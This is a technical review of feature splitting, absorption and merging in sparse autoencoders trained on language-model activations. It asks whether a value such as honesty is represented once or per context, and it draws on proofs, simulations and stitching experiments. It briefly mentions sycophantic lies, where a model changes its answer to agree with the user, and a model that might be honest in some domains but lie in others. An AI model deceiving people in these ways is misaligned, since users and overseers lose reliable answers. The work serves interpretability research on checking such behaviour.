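# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and when a value in a language model counts as one

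## What a sparse dictionary is, and three ways a value can be one thing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary, is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few units from a long list, whose length the researchers choose. People can often name what a unit responds to, such as French text, Arabic script or places in Australia. With a longer list, several narrower units often replace one that looked like a single concept. Researchers call this feature splitting.

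Splitting makes it hard to say how many values a model has. For example, a dictionary with a few thousand units might contain one that is active whenever the model gives an honest answer. A dictionary with ten times as many units, trained on the same model, might instead have separate units for honesty about medicine, law and code, and no general one. It is then unclear whether the model has one value or three. The unification claim is that a model uses one shared representation of a value across contexts, rather than a separate one for each.

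The number of representations a model has for honesty affects what people can conclude from tests. If the model uses the same one everywhere, then good results on medical and legal questions are evidence that it will be honest about code, and a correction in one area should carry over to the others. If it uses a separate one for each area, it can pass in two areas and lie in the third, and editing one representation leaves the others unchanged.

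Theorists disagree about which of these to expect. In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of human values, a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward centre, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the meeting, and a "shard" tied to friendship forms. Influences that form this way may stay tied to the situations that produced them. The introduction to a 2023 interview with Pope on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, raises the question of whether superhuman AI will pursue one coherent utility function or look more like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

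Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes the opposite tendency, in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. In his reply to shard theory, Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty is only a means, and starts lying whenever that is useful. He calls the idea speculative and says the reverse could also happen. An AI that values resources in general, but whose further training involves only money, might end up valuing only money.

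Behavioural tests have not settled whether a value in a language model is one thing. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models were more consistent. Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell below 1% in the largest models, and a single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reused 100 of those outcomes. They had a language model write seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model with a stable preference should never pick a better version less often than a worse one. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-Mini met that standard on 74.3% of the seven-step curves, and the larger GPT-5.4 on only 58.6%. The standard is strict, since one small dip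 fails a whole curve, but it is equally strict for both models. Both studies measure only choices. A sparse dictionary seems to offer a way to look inside the model and count its values, so it is a problem if the count depends on how many entries the dictionary has.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, this vector has 8,192 entries. Most work on dictionaries assumes that a property the model represents corresponds to a direction in this space, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the properties present. Here, a feature means a property that the model itself represents.

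Looking for each feature in its own neuron, that is, in one entry of the vector, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. Any further directions must overlap with others, so reading off one feature picks up some interference from the features it overlaps with.

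Shi and colleagues work through a small example with three feature directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. If only one feature is present, with strength t, a readout along its own direction gives t, and readouts along the other two give −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers all three feature strengths exactly, even though the space has only two dimensions. If all three features are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when no feature is present. Superposition works well as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

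The dimension of the activation no longer limits the number of features, which makes values hard to count. A model whose activations have 8,192 entries could have many more than 8,192 features, and nobody knows the number in advance.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

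Here x is an activation with n entries, and f is a list of m numbers, one for each unit, or latent, of the dictionary. Each row of W_enc is the detector for one latent, and its dot product with x, plus the latent's bias, gives a score. The function σ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, so each latent is either inactive or active with some positive strength. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector that the latent adds to the rebuilt activation x̂ in proportion to its strength. A latent's detector and decoder direction need not point the same way.

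Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small over a large number of activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without the penalty, a wide dictionary could rebuild activations using most of its latents, and no single latent would need to mean anything. Researchers usually also fix the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

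The experimenter makes two choices that matter for splitting, the width m, which is the number of latents, and L0, which is the average number of latents active on one token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on the 512 neurons of a one-layer model at widths from 512 to 131,072, using 8 billion activations. With the loss above, the experimenter controls L0 indirectly through λ. In a variant called TopK, the encoder fixes L0 directly by keeping a set number of the highest scores and zeroing the rest. Neither number is a measurement of the model. Shi and colleagues stress that the width of a dictionary is a setting, distinct from the unknown number of features.

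The loss also has no term for whether a latent matches a feature. Many papers still call the latents "features", but Shi and colleagues avoid this because the method has yet to establish that match. They have good reason to be cautious, since SAEs whose decoder directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### The base64 latent that became three

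Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting and published the first example of it. Their example was base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. In their dictionary of 512 latents, one latent seemed to be active on every token of base64 strings. In a dictionary of 4,096, three latents together covered those tokens, and in one of 16,384, many more did.

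One of the three latents responded most strongly to letters and another to digits. This difference is useful for prediction because the model's tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into a single token, so a digit token suggests that the next token will not be a digit. The digit latent accordingly gave less weight to digits as the next token. The third latent had no obvious rule, but its strong response to the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces, was a clue. Its strongest examples contained base64 that decodes to ASCII, the standard code for plain text, and none of the strongest examples for the other two latents did.

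Bricken and colleagues explained this as a matter of resolution. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters. A smaller dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so it covers each cluster with broader ones. If they are right, the exact width matters less than one would think, and a narrow dictionary is a useful summary of a wide one.

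They had some evidence for it. Related latents had decoder directions at small angles to one another, and the narrower latents differed both in when they were active and in which next words they made more likely. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose made "denominator" and "theorem" more likely as the next word. A narrower one for machine learning text did the same for "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra did so for "quotient" and "subgroup".

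They also found that latents at one width both split and merge at the next. This fits the picture less well, because pure magnification should produce a tree, with each narrow latent under one broad latent. Alongside the conjecture, Shi and colleagues give another possible explanation of splitting, that a finer division may simply improve the dictionary's training score without uncovering anything further in the model. Later researchers looked for canonical units that would stay the same as width changes.

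The base64 case is also favourable because anyone can decode a string and check whether it contains ASCII text. No such procedure exists for honesty, so a researcher first has to decide what the latents for medicine and law would have in common.

### Parents and children

A feature is the child of another feature, its parent, when it is present only where the parent is. "Base64 text that encodes ASCII" is a child of "base64 text", and honesty in medicine would be a child of honesty in general. Similarly, a child latent is active only where its parent latent is *or should be*. Trained dictionaries do not always reproduce this hierarchy. In absorption, a parent latent is inactive on some inputs where its concept is present, because a child latent carries the parent's direction there. A latent labeled "honesty" might cover honesty everywhere except in medicine and law. In hedging, a dictionary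 that is too narrow merges correlated features into one latent, so a single honesty latent may combine three features.

### Probes, steering and ablation

Dictionaries are one of several tools for finding a value inside a model. Another is the probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit with labels. To find honesty, for example, they collect activations x from honest and dishonest answers and look for a direction w such that the product w·x separates the two groups. The encoder of an SAE does something related without labels, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random weights.

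To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene. Steering adds a direction d to the activation x while the model runs, replacing x with x + αd, where α sets the strength. The direction can come from a probe or, as in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), from the decoder of an SAE. *Steering LLMs?* instead clamps a chosen latent to a set value. In ablation, researchers subtract the part of x that lies along d, or set a latent to zero, and look at what changes in the output.

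A model can contain a neuron that detects something and barely depend on that neuron. Shi and colleagues review an experiment on single neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss of a model with 70 million parameters by 8%, but ablating one in a model with 6.9 billion parameters raised it by only 0.2%. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) similarly distinguishes latents that mostly track the input from those that mostly affect the output. A latent that picks out honest passages may do little to make the model's answers honest.

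### One latent, one direction, one effect

A value may be one thing in any of three senses. It is *one latent* if a single unit in a dictionary is active wherever the value is at work. It is *one direction* if the same direction in the activations, or the same part of a small subspace, carries it in every context. (Sharing a small subspace is not enough, since three unrelated directions also span one.) It is *one effect* if it has a single causal role, so that intervening on it changes behaviour in the same way across contexts.

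The honesty example shows how a model can satisfy one of these and fail another, because a value stored along one direction can be split across several latents. Suppose the model stores honesty along a direction h, and the topics of medicine, law and code along three further directions, with all four perpendicular to one another and of length one. The activation for an honest medical answer is h plus the medicine direction, and likewise for law and code. A wide dictionary can devote one latent to each of these sums. Any two of the resulting decoder directions have a cosine of 0.5, so they look only moderately alike, and none of the three latents represents honesty alone. But h is present in all three, and a probe along h reads honesty equally well in all three topics.

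Now suppose the model instead has three unrelated directions, one for honesty in each field. A dictionary too narrow to give each direction its own latent can learn a single latent along their sum, which is active in all three fields even though the model has no single direction for honesty. A probe fitted on examples from all three fields together can also learn the sum and classify every example correctly. A stricter test is to fit the probe on medicine alone and try it on law. In this second model, such a probe would do no better than guessing.

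Even then, a probe's failure to transfer is hard to interpret. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a probe fitted on one domain may capture a mixture of general and specific directions, so poor transfer can mean that the probe missed the general one. Their experiments come closest to a real version of the honesty example. They fitted probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but nearly all of them failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They scored about 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe fitted on all the domains together did well on all of them.

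Taken alone, that joint probe could be a sum of the kind just described. But Ying and colleagues also extracted several perpendicular directions that each worked across all the domains. After removing these from the activations, they searched each domain again and found directions that still worked well in their own domain but fell towards chance elsewhere. The same model seems to have both general and domain-specific directions for truth, so asking whether there is one direction or three may be the wrong question.

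In the interventions, steering along the domain-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse. On this evidence, truthfulness in this model is close to being one direction, but steering toward it doesn't have one consistent effect. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the general direction may play no part in making the output truthful.

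Conversely, three separate directions at an early layer could feed one mechanism at a later layer, so that steering along any of them would have the same result. So the layer matters too, and there is direct evidence of this for probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe fitted on simple factual statements is nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, the same kind of probe classifies nearly all true negated statements as false and nearly all false ones as true. In the middle layers it handles both kinds of statement correctly. Researchers who looked only at the early layers would conclude that the model has separate notions of truth for statements with and without "not", but they would find a single notion a few layers later.

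## Proofs and simulations of why sparse training splits and merges features

The training loss does not refer to the model's features, so two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well while dividing them up differently. Their losses can then differ only in the sparsity penalty. When one feature is the child of another, a dictionary whose latents match the features does not have the lowest penalty.

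### Absorption with two latents

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that absorption lowers the loss when one feature implies another, and Shi and colleagues give a compact version of the argument. Let the parent feature have direction v₁ and the child direction v₂, perpendicular to each other and of length one. Each has strength 1 whenever it is present, and the child is present only when the parent is. An activation is therefore 0, v₁ or v₁ + v₂. The dictionary has two latents, a ReLU and no biases. Its detectors u and decoder directions D depend on a single number δ between 0 and 1:

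$$u_1 = v_1 - \delta v_2, \quad u_2 = v_2, \qquad D_1 = v_1, \quad D_2 = v_2 + \delta v_1$$

At δ = 0, each latent matches one feature. As δ grows, the child latent's decoder direction includes more of the parent's direction, and the child's presence lowers the parent latent's score.

Suppose the parent is honesty, present on 25% of inputs, and the child is honesty in medicine, present on 5%. The strengths follow from the dot products:

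| Features present | Share of inputs | Parent latent | Child latent | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 0 | v₁ |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1 − δ | 1 | v₁ + v₂ |

In the bottom row, the two latents add up to (1 − δ)v₁ + (v₂ + δv₁), and the δ terms cancel. So the reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the penalty changes. If p₁₀ is the share of inputs with only the parent and p₁₁ the share with both, the average total strength is

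$$p_{10}\cdot 1 + p_{11}\big((1-\delta) + 1\big) = p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1. At δ = 1, the honesty latent is inactive on every honest medical answer, because the child latent already supplies the honesty direction there. Someone who checked the honesty latent's strongest examples would see only honest answers and no sign that the latent misses the medical ones.

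The penalty falls less if decoder directions have the usual fixed length of one. D₂ has length √(1 + δ²), so after rescaling, the child latent needs an activation of √(1 + δ²) to add the same vector. The penalty becomes p₁₀ + p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which still decreases as δ increases, but only to about 0.27.

The shift adds no reconstruction error because the child never occurs alone. If it did, the child latent would add δv₁ to an activation that contains no v₁, producing an error of δ². If the two features were instead independent, at the same rates of 25% and 5%, the child would occur alone on 3.75% of inputs and with the parent on 1.25%. Balancing the error against the reduction in the penalty then gives a best δ of λ/6, which is close to no absorption when the penalty weight λ is small.

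Now suppose that every honest answer is about exactly one of medicine, law or code. The same shift works for all three children at once. The honesty detector subtracts all three child directions, and each child latent takes on part of the honesty direction. At δ = 0, two latents are active on every honest answer, and the penalty is 0.50. At δ = 1, the honesty latent is never active, and the penalty is 0.25 (0.35 with decoder directions of length one). The dictionary then has one latent for honesty in each field and no active latent for honesty in general, although the model has had a single honesty direction throughout.

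The algebra shows that a dictionary that matches the features can lower its loss by moving away from them. It covers only one family of dictionaries. Shi and colleagues note that it assumes perpendicular directions, equal strengths, decoder directions of unrestricted length and no biases. They also note that it does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

### Four features in fifty dimensions

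Chanin and colleagues also ran a simulation to see what solution training reaches. They chose four random perpendicular feature directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%, and each had strength 1 whenever it was present. They then trained a dictionary of four latents on 100 million activations built from these features.

When the features were independent, the dictionary recovered all four, with one latent for each. The experimenters then made the second feature occur only together with the first, still on 5% of inputs, changing nothing else. The latent for the first feature kept the right decoder direction but was active only when the second feature was absent. The latent for the second feature had a decoder direction that combined both features. The dictionary again recovered the two features outside the hierarchy perfectly.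 This solution is the δ = 1 end of the family above, and training reached it from a random start.

Absorption was also visible in the trained dictionary. The child latent's detector pointed along the child alone, while its decoder direction pointed along parent and child together. Chanin and colleagues suggest that such mismatches could help find absorption, or even recover the hierarchy of features in a language model, though they warn that a mismatch may have other causes.

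The simulation is an easy case because the four features have more than enough room and an input contains fewer than one of them on average.

### A condition that every parent and child violate

Absorption and splitting both follow from a more general result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026). Dorrell gives a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy, without assuming anything about how the data arose. The condition constrains the angles between decoder directions and which latents are active together.

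For two latents, A and B, the condition uses B's strengths after subtracting their mean over all inputs and dividing by the size of the lowest resulting value, so that "inactive" becomes −1. The cosine between the two decoder directions, with its sign reversed, must lie within the range of these rescaled values on inputs where A is inactive. The same must hold with A and B exchanged.

Let A be the honesty latent and B the latent for honesty in medicine, each matched to its feature. B is inactive whenever A is, and the range shrinks to the single value −1. The cosine would have to be exactly 1, so the two latents would have the same direction. Therefore, no optimal dictionary contains both a strict parent latent and its strict child.

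Latents that are never active together easily meet the condition. Suppose B is active with strength 1 on 5% of inputs, and A is inactive on all of those. Then B covers both −1 and 0.95/0.05 = 19 while A is inactive. Every cosine lies between −1 and 1, so any angle is allowed. The upper end of the range stays at or above 1 as long as B is inactive at least half the time.

A dictionary can therefore satisfy the condition by turning a hierarchy into separate categories. Full splitting produces the categories "honest about medicine", "honest about law" and "honest about code", while absorption produces "honest about medicine" and "honest, but not about medicine". Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "not one of the others".

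In the limit of a very wide dictionary, splitting can go so far that an optimal solution gives each input its own latent. Suppose two latents are active on the same input and add the vectors a and b. A single latent along a + b could do the same with strength ‖a + b‖, which is less than ‖a‖ + ‖b‖ unless the two vectors point the same way. With enough spare latents, every such replacement lowers the penalty. Inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the decoder's bias, and inputs within a distance λ of the bias need none.

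This conflicts with the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover the model's true features. Under this loss, splitting would continue past those features until there were no more distinct inputs to separate. Practical SAEs are far from this limit, however. Dorrell's theory lets the strengths take the best values for each input, whereas an ordinary SAE must compute them with one dot product and a bias per latent. The width at which the argument is guaranteed to apply also grows with the square of the number of inputs.

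Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for the eighth block of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The 3,700 latents that were active often enough form about 14 million pairs. No pair violated the condition on the kind of web text used for training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent, for French loan words in English text, was active so widely on French Wikipedia that it became the parent of a latent for words like "as". A researcher who applies a dictionary to text unlike its training data may therefore find a hierarchy of latents that training would have removed.

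The clean result on web text only mildly supports the theory. A single token on which the child latent is active without its parent is enough to pass the test, so a loose hierarchy with rare exceptions would also pass.

### Three values in three contexts

Features can split even without a hierarchy. For example, a model might represent three values (honesty, kindness and fairness) and three contexts (medicine, law and code). Each of the six has its own direction, all perpendicular to each other and of length one, and every input involves one value and one context. The activation for an input involving fairness and law is the fairness direction plus the law direction.

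A dictionary with six latents can match the features exactly, with two latents active on each input for a penalty of 2. If the dictionary has nine latents, it can have one for each combination. Only one latent is then active on each input, with strength √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. An ordinary encoder can also compute the nine latents. A detector along "honesty plus medicine" scores 2 on honest medical answers, 1 on inputs that share only the value or only the context, and 0 on the rest, so a bias of −1 leaves only honest medical answers with a positive score.

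The nine-latent dictionary has no single latent for "honesty". Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions isn't enough to identify the honesty latents, because "honest about medicine" has a cosine of 0.5 with both "honest about law" and "fair about medicine". If the nine latents are laid out in a grid with values as rows and contexts as columns, exchanging rows and columns leaves every cosine unchanged, so we can't distinguish values from contexts using the cosines alone.

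Unequal strengths would break the tie, but this would not help. If the contexts were twice as strong as the values, latents that share a context would have a cosine of 0.8, and latents that share a value would have a cosine of only 0.2. The latents would then cluster most obviously by context, into medicine, law and code.

The decoder directions still contain the information about honesty. Averaging the directions of the three honest latents and subtracting the average of all nine cancels the contexts and leaves the honesty direction minus the mean of the three value directions. To do this, a researcher must already know which three latents to average, which they can learn only from the inputs that activate the latents or from interventions.

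### When a split is worth its bits

The sparsity penalty is lower for combinations in both examples, whether or not the combinations are useful to anyone. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a different measure. They treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone else, and count the bits that the message needs. Sending one activation takes at most about

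$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

bits, where B is the number of bits for each strength and log₂ m is the number needed to say which of the m latents is active. Widening a dictionary usually lowers L0 but raises log₂ m, so the extra latents are no longer free.

For a public GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary at the other extreme has one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues put its total at 13,993 bits, which seems to come from multiplying the two terms in the bracket. Adding them, as in the formula, gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405. The comparison slightly favors the ordinary dictionary, because its reconstruction explains 93% of the variance and the other two codes lose nothing.

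The same idea gives a criterion for a single split. Let A and B be features that are each present or absent, with probabilities p_A and p_B, and let p_AB be the probability that both are present. A dictionary can have one latent for A and one for B, or three that are never active together: A alone, B alone, and both. The split always lowers L0, from p_A + p_B to p_A + p_B − p_AB. The average numbers of bits are

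$$\text{general: } H(p_A) + H(p_B), \qquad \text{split: } H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$$

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the average cost of saying whether something with probability p is present. When A and B are nearly independent, the general latents need fewer bits. When they often occur together, the split does.

For example, if each feature is present on 10% of inputs, the two dictionaries tie when both features are present on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of roughly 0.16. The table applies the formulas to this pair and to the values and contexts above. In its last row, each value is present on only 5% of inputs, whatever the context, and no two values occur together. The split dictionary then needs twelve latents, nine for the combinations and three for contexts with no value.

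| Case | General latents | Split latents |
|---|---|---|
| A and B on 10% of inputs each, independent | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| A and B on 10% each, both on 8% | 0.94 bits | 0.69 bits |
| One value and one context on every input | 5.5 bits | 4.5 bits |
| One context on every input, each value on 5% | 3.61 bits | 3.68 bits |

The split latents have lower L0 in all four rows. A general honesty latent gives a shorter description length only when values are rare, and even then the margin is small. Description length measures how efficiently the latents encode a particular body of text, so the result for honesty changes with how often the text involves honesty, even if the model stays the same.

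It also fails to undo absorption in an ordinary dictionary. At the rates of 25% and 5% used earlier, coding latents that match the parent and child takes 1.10 bits, while coding the absorbed pair takes 1.01. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest sending the child's strength only when the parent is active. This takes H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.20) = 0.99 bits here, and it always takes fewer than coding the absorbed pair, but it needs a dictionary with a built-in tree.

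The only experiment by Ayonrinde and colleagues on trained dictionaries used images of handwritten digits. They compared dictionaries of different widths with the same reconstruction error. Wide dictionaries with a low L0 had latents that looked like whole digits from the training set, and narrow ones with a high L0 had latents for small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. They did not test whether choosing the shortest description would select recognisable concepts in a language model, and this method requires training many dictionaries to choose from.

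### A binary attribute spread over ten latents

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes a simple attribute that splits into pieces without names, unlike those in the examples so far. The paper studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Three attributes describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. The position attribute has only two possible values.

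They first built a labeled dictionary. For each value of each attribute, they averaged the activations of all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall mean. To edit an attribute, they removed the vector for its current value and added the vector for another. In more than 80% of cases, the model then gave the same answer as when they replaced the activation with one from a sentence that had the other value. One vector per value is therefore enough to control position.

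They then trained SAEs without labels on the same task. At one attention head in layer 10, the position attribute was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with the same position value. The sets hardly overlapped, and none had a recognisable meaning. SAEs trained from other random starts, or on other sentences, contained position latents that resembled these more than chance would predict, so overfitting is not the whole explanation.

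To test whether the loss alone could cause this, Makelov and colleagues constructed data with two components. Each data point in a 100-dimensional space is either +μ or −μ, where μ is a fixed vector of length 2, plus random noise of variance 1 in every dimension. An SAE with two latents finds both components when the penalty weight λ is moderate, between 1 and 3.

They compared the best possible two-latent dictionary with an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents. To build the untrained one, they drew 1,000 random vectors from a scaled copy of the data distribution and used them as detectors. They rescaled the same vectors to length one for the decoder directions and gave every latent the same bias. For each penalty weight λ, they tuned only the scale. The random dictionary had a lower total loss at every λ up to about 7, beyond which the two-latent dictionary was active on fewer than 2% of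 inputs anyway. More data would not reverse the result, because the construction does not depend on a training sample. Wide dictionaries trained on this data also ended up with many active latents.

The noise accounts for at least part of the advantage. Its average squared length is 100, compared with 4 for μ, and two latents along a single line can't reconstruct any of the noise in the other 99 dimensions. Each additional latent can reconstruct some of it. In a language model, everything else that varies in the activation, such as names, topics and sentence structure, corresponds to this noise. A wide dictionary can lower its loss by tying an attribute to accidental combinations of these.

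Makelov and colleagues do not consider the split of the position attribute necessarily an error, because position may not be part of the best sparse description of what the model computes. Shi and colleagues found no study that uses interventions to test whether the latents in this split have different roles.

The same experiments also showed that an attribute can get hardly any latents. The activations of that attention head contain both names, and removing either one changes the model's output by a similar amount, but the vectors for the non-repeated name are slightly longer on average. Over a wide range of widths and penalty weights, the dictionaries often had a latent for each of the 216 possible non-repeated names, but never for more than 22 of the repeated ones. When the experimenters shrank the longer vectors, latents for the repeated names began to appear. Other values could also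 affect the model's behaviour without having their own latents if their vectors are slightly shorter than those of the values that accompany them.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

Most of these arguments compare the losses of finished dictionaries, but training need not find the dictionary with the lowest loss. It apparently did not in a much larger simulation by Plascencia (2026), *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, which followed a protocol set out in advance as an open problem. The simulation measures how often an SAE recovers, merges or splits known features, depending on how many of them are nested, how strong the penalty is and how wide the dictionary is. A latent counts as merging two features if it points along a mixture of them, as an absorbing child latent does.

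The simulation had 256 features in 64 dimensions, paired at random into possible parents and children. Each feature was present on 1 input in 32, or 1 in 1,024 if it was a nested child. Plascencia trained 20 dictionaries from different random starts in each of ten settings. Most settings used 256 latents, and one used 512.

None of the 200 dictionaries recovered the full set of features, and none contained a merged latent. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the decoder direction closest to a typical feature had a cosine of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with it, below the 0.95 required for recovery. The dictionaries also had 10 to 28 times as many active latents as the true description. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. Doubling the training time in one setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 dictionaries, trained with a more usual procedure across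 all 165 settings of the protocol, also showed no recovery and no merges.

These results are weak evidence about absorption. The dictionaries failed just as badly when no features were nested, so the hierarchy did not cause the failure, and latents so far from the individual features could hardly form clean mixtures of two. The conditions were also much harder than in the simulation by Chanin and colleagues. About eight features were present at once, compared with an average of 0.4 in theirs, and there were four times as many features as dimensions. Plascencia also suggests that the basic SAE design and the strict thresholds may have contributed. Some of the excess activity may be negligible, since the protocol counts a latent as active at any strength above 0.00000001.

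These results limit what one can infer from the proofs. An argument about the lowest possible loss explains which way the loss pushes, but a particular trained dictionary may be far from that optimum. It can rebuild activations almost perfectly with latents that match neither single features nor neat combinations of them. Width had the largest effect of anything Plascencia varied. With 512 latents, the share of recovered features rose from 0.1% to 3.6%, and some dictionaries had two latents for one feature, which happened in no other setting.

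### Too few latents, or the wrong number active

A narrow dictionary tends to make the opposite error, merging separate features. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for honesty and politeness. Each is present on 20% of inputs, and both are present on 15%. If a dictionary has only one latent for the two, a latent for honesty alone leaves an average squared error of 0.20 because it misses politeness. A latent along the sum of the two directions leaves only 0.05, so it has the lower loss unless the sparsity weight is very large. A researcher who looked at the examples that activate this merged latent most strongly would find answers that are both honest and polite, and might label it "good assistant".

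Shi and colleagues report that this effect, called hedging, comes from the reconstruction term and grows stronger as the dictionary narrows, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity term. A wider dictionary therefore reduces hedging but allows more absorption and splitting.

A parent feature can also merge with its child. Dorrell shows that if an optimal dictionary has a latent for dogs and none for labradors, the dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. In the earlier example, honesty is on for 25% of inputs and honesty in medicine for 5%. If a single latent is equally strong on all honest answers, its error is lowest when its decoder direction is the honesty direction plus a fifth of the medicine direction. Steering with that latent would also push the model slightly towards medicine.

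The case for merging is weaker when features never occur together. If the three unrelated honesty directions from the previous section are perpendicular and equally common, one latent along their sum leaves the same error as a latent for medicine alone and has a higher penalty. But if the directions have any positive overlap, the latent along the sum leaves less error. A general honesty latent in a narrow dictionary could therefore come from a slight resemblance between three separate representations.

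L0 matters in a similar way, because if fewer latents may be active than there are features present, some latents have to cover more than one feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that latents mixed correlated features when L0 was too low and mixed features more arbitrarily when it was too high. The two concluded that L0 is too low in many commonly used dictionaries. So even a dictionary with plenty of latents could use a single latent for several values that usually appear together.

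The autoencoder's loss alone can thus produce one latent or several for a value, however the model represents that value, so the number of latents is poor evidence for or against the unification claim. Shi and colleagues add that a model may itself merge features that usually occur together, in which case a merged latent describes the model correctly. Reconstruction error can be low in all of these cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence about the model's own representation.

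## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes on the same model

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a wide enough dictionary would recover a model's true features. If so, widening a dictionary should eventually add nothing new, because every feature would already have its own latent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for this in trained dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves out nothing the model represents) and atomic (none of its units combines simpler ones). With a canonical dictionary, a researcher could count a model's representations of honesty by counting the latents for honesty.

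"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that no dictionary width gives a canonical set of features, because narrow dictionaries miss some features and many latents in wide ones are combinations of other features. Its evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than its evidence that latents in wide ones are combinations.

### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

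Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The smallest had 768 latents, and each dictionary after it doubled that number, up to 98,304. The average squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 across the series, while L0 rose only from 35 to 44. The error was still falling at the last doubling.

A wide dictionary could have a lower error because it has latents for things that the narrow one misses, or because it describes the same things more finely. To separate these explanations, they used a procedure called stitching, which moves latents from a wide dictionary into a narrow one. This works without retraining because each latent adds its own vector to the rebuilt activation. The procedure has four steps:

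1. For each latent in the wide dictionary, find the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the narrow dictionary.
2. If this cosine is at most 0.7, call the latent novel. Otherwise, call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Add the novel latents to the narrow dictionary.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every narrow latent with which it has a cosine above 0.7. Wherever links join latents into a group, take out the narrow latents in that group and put in the wide ones.

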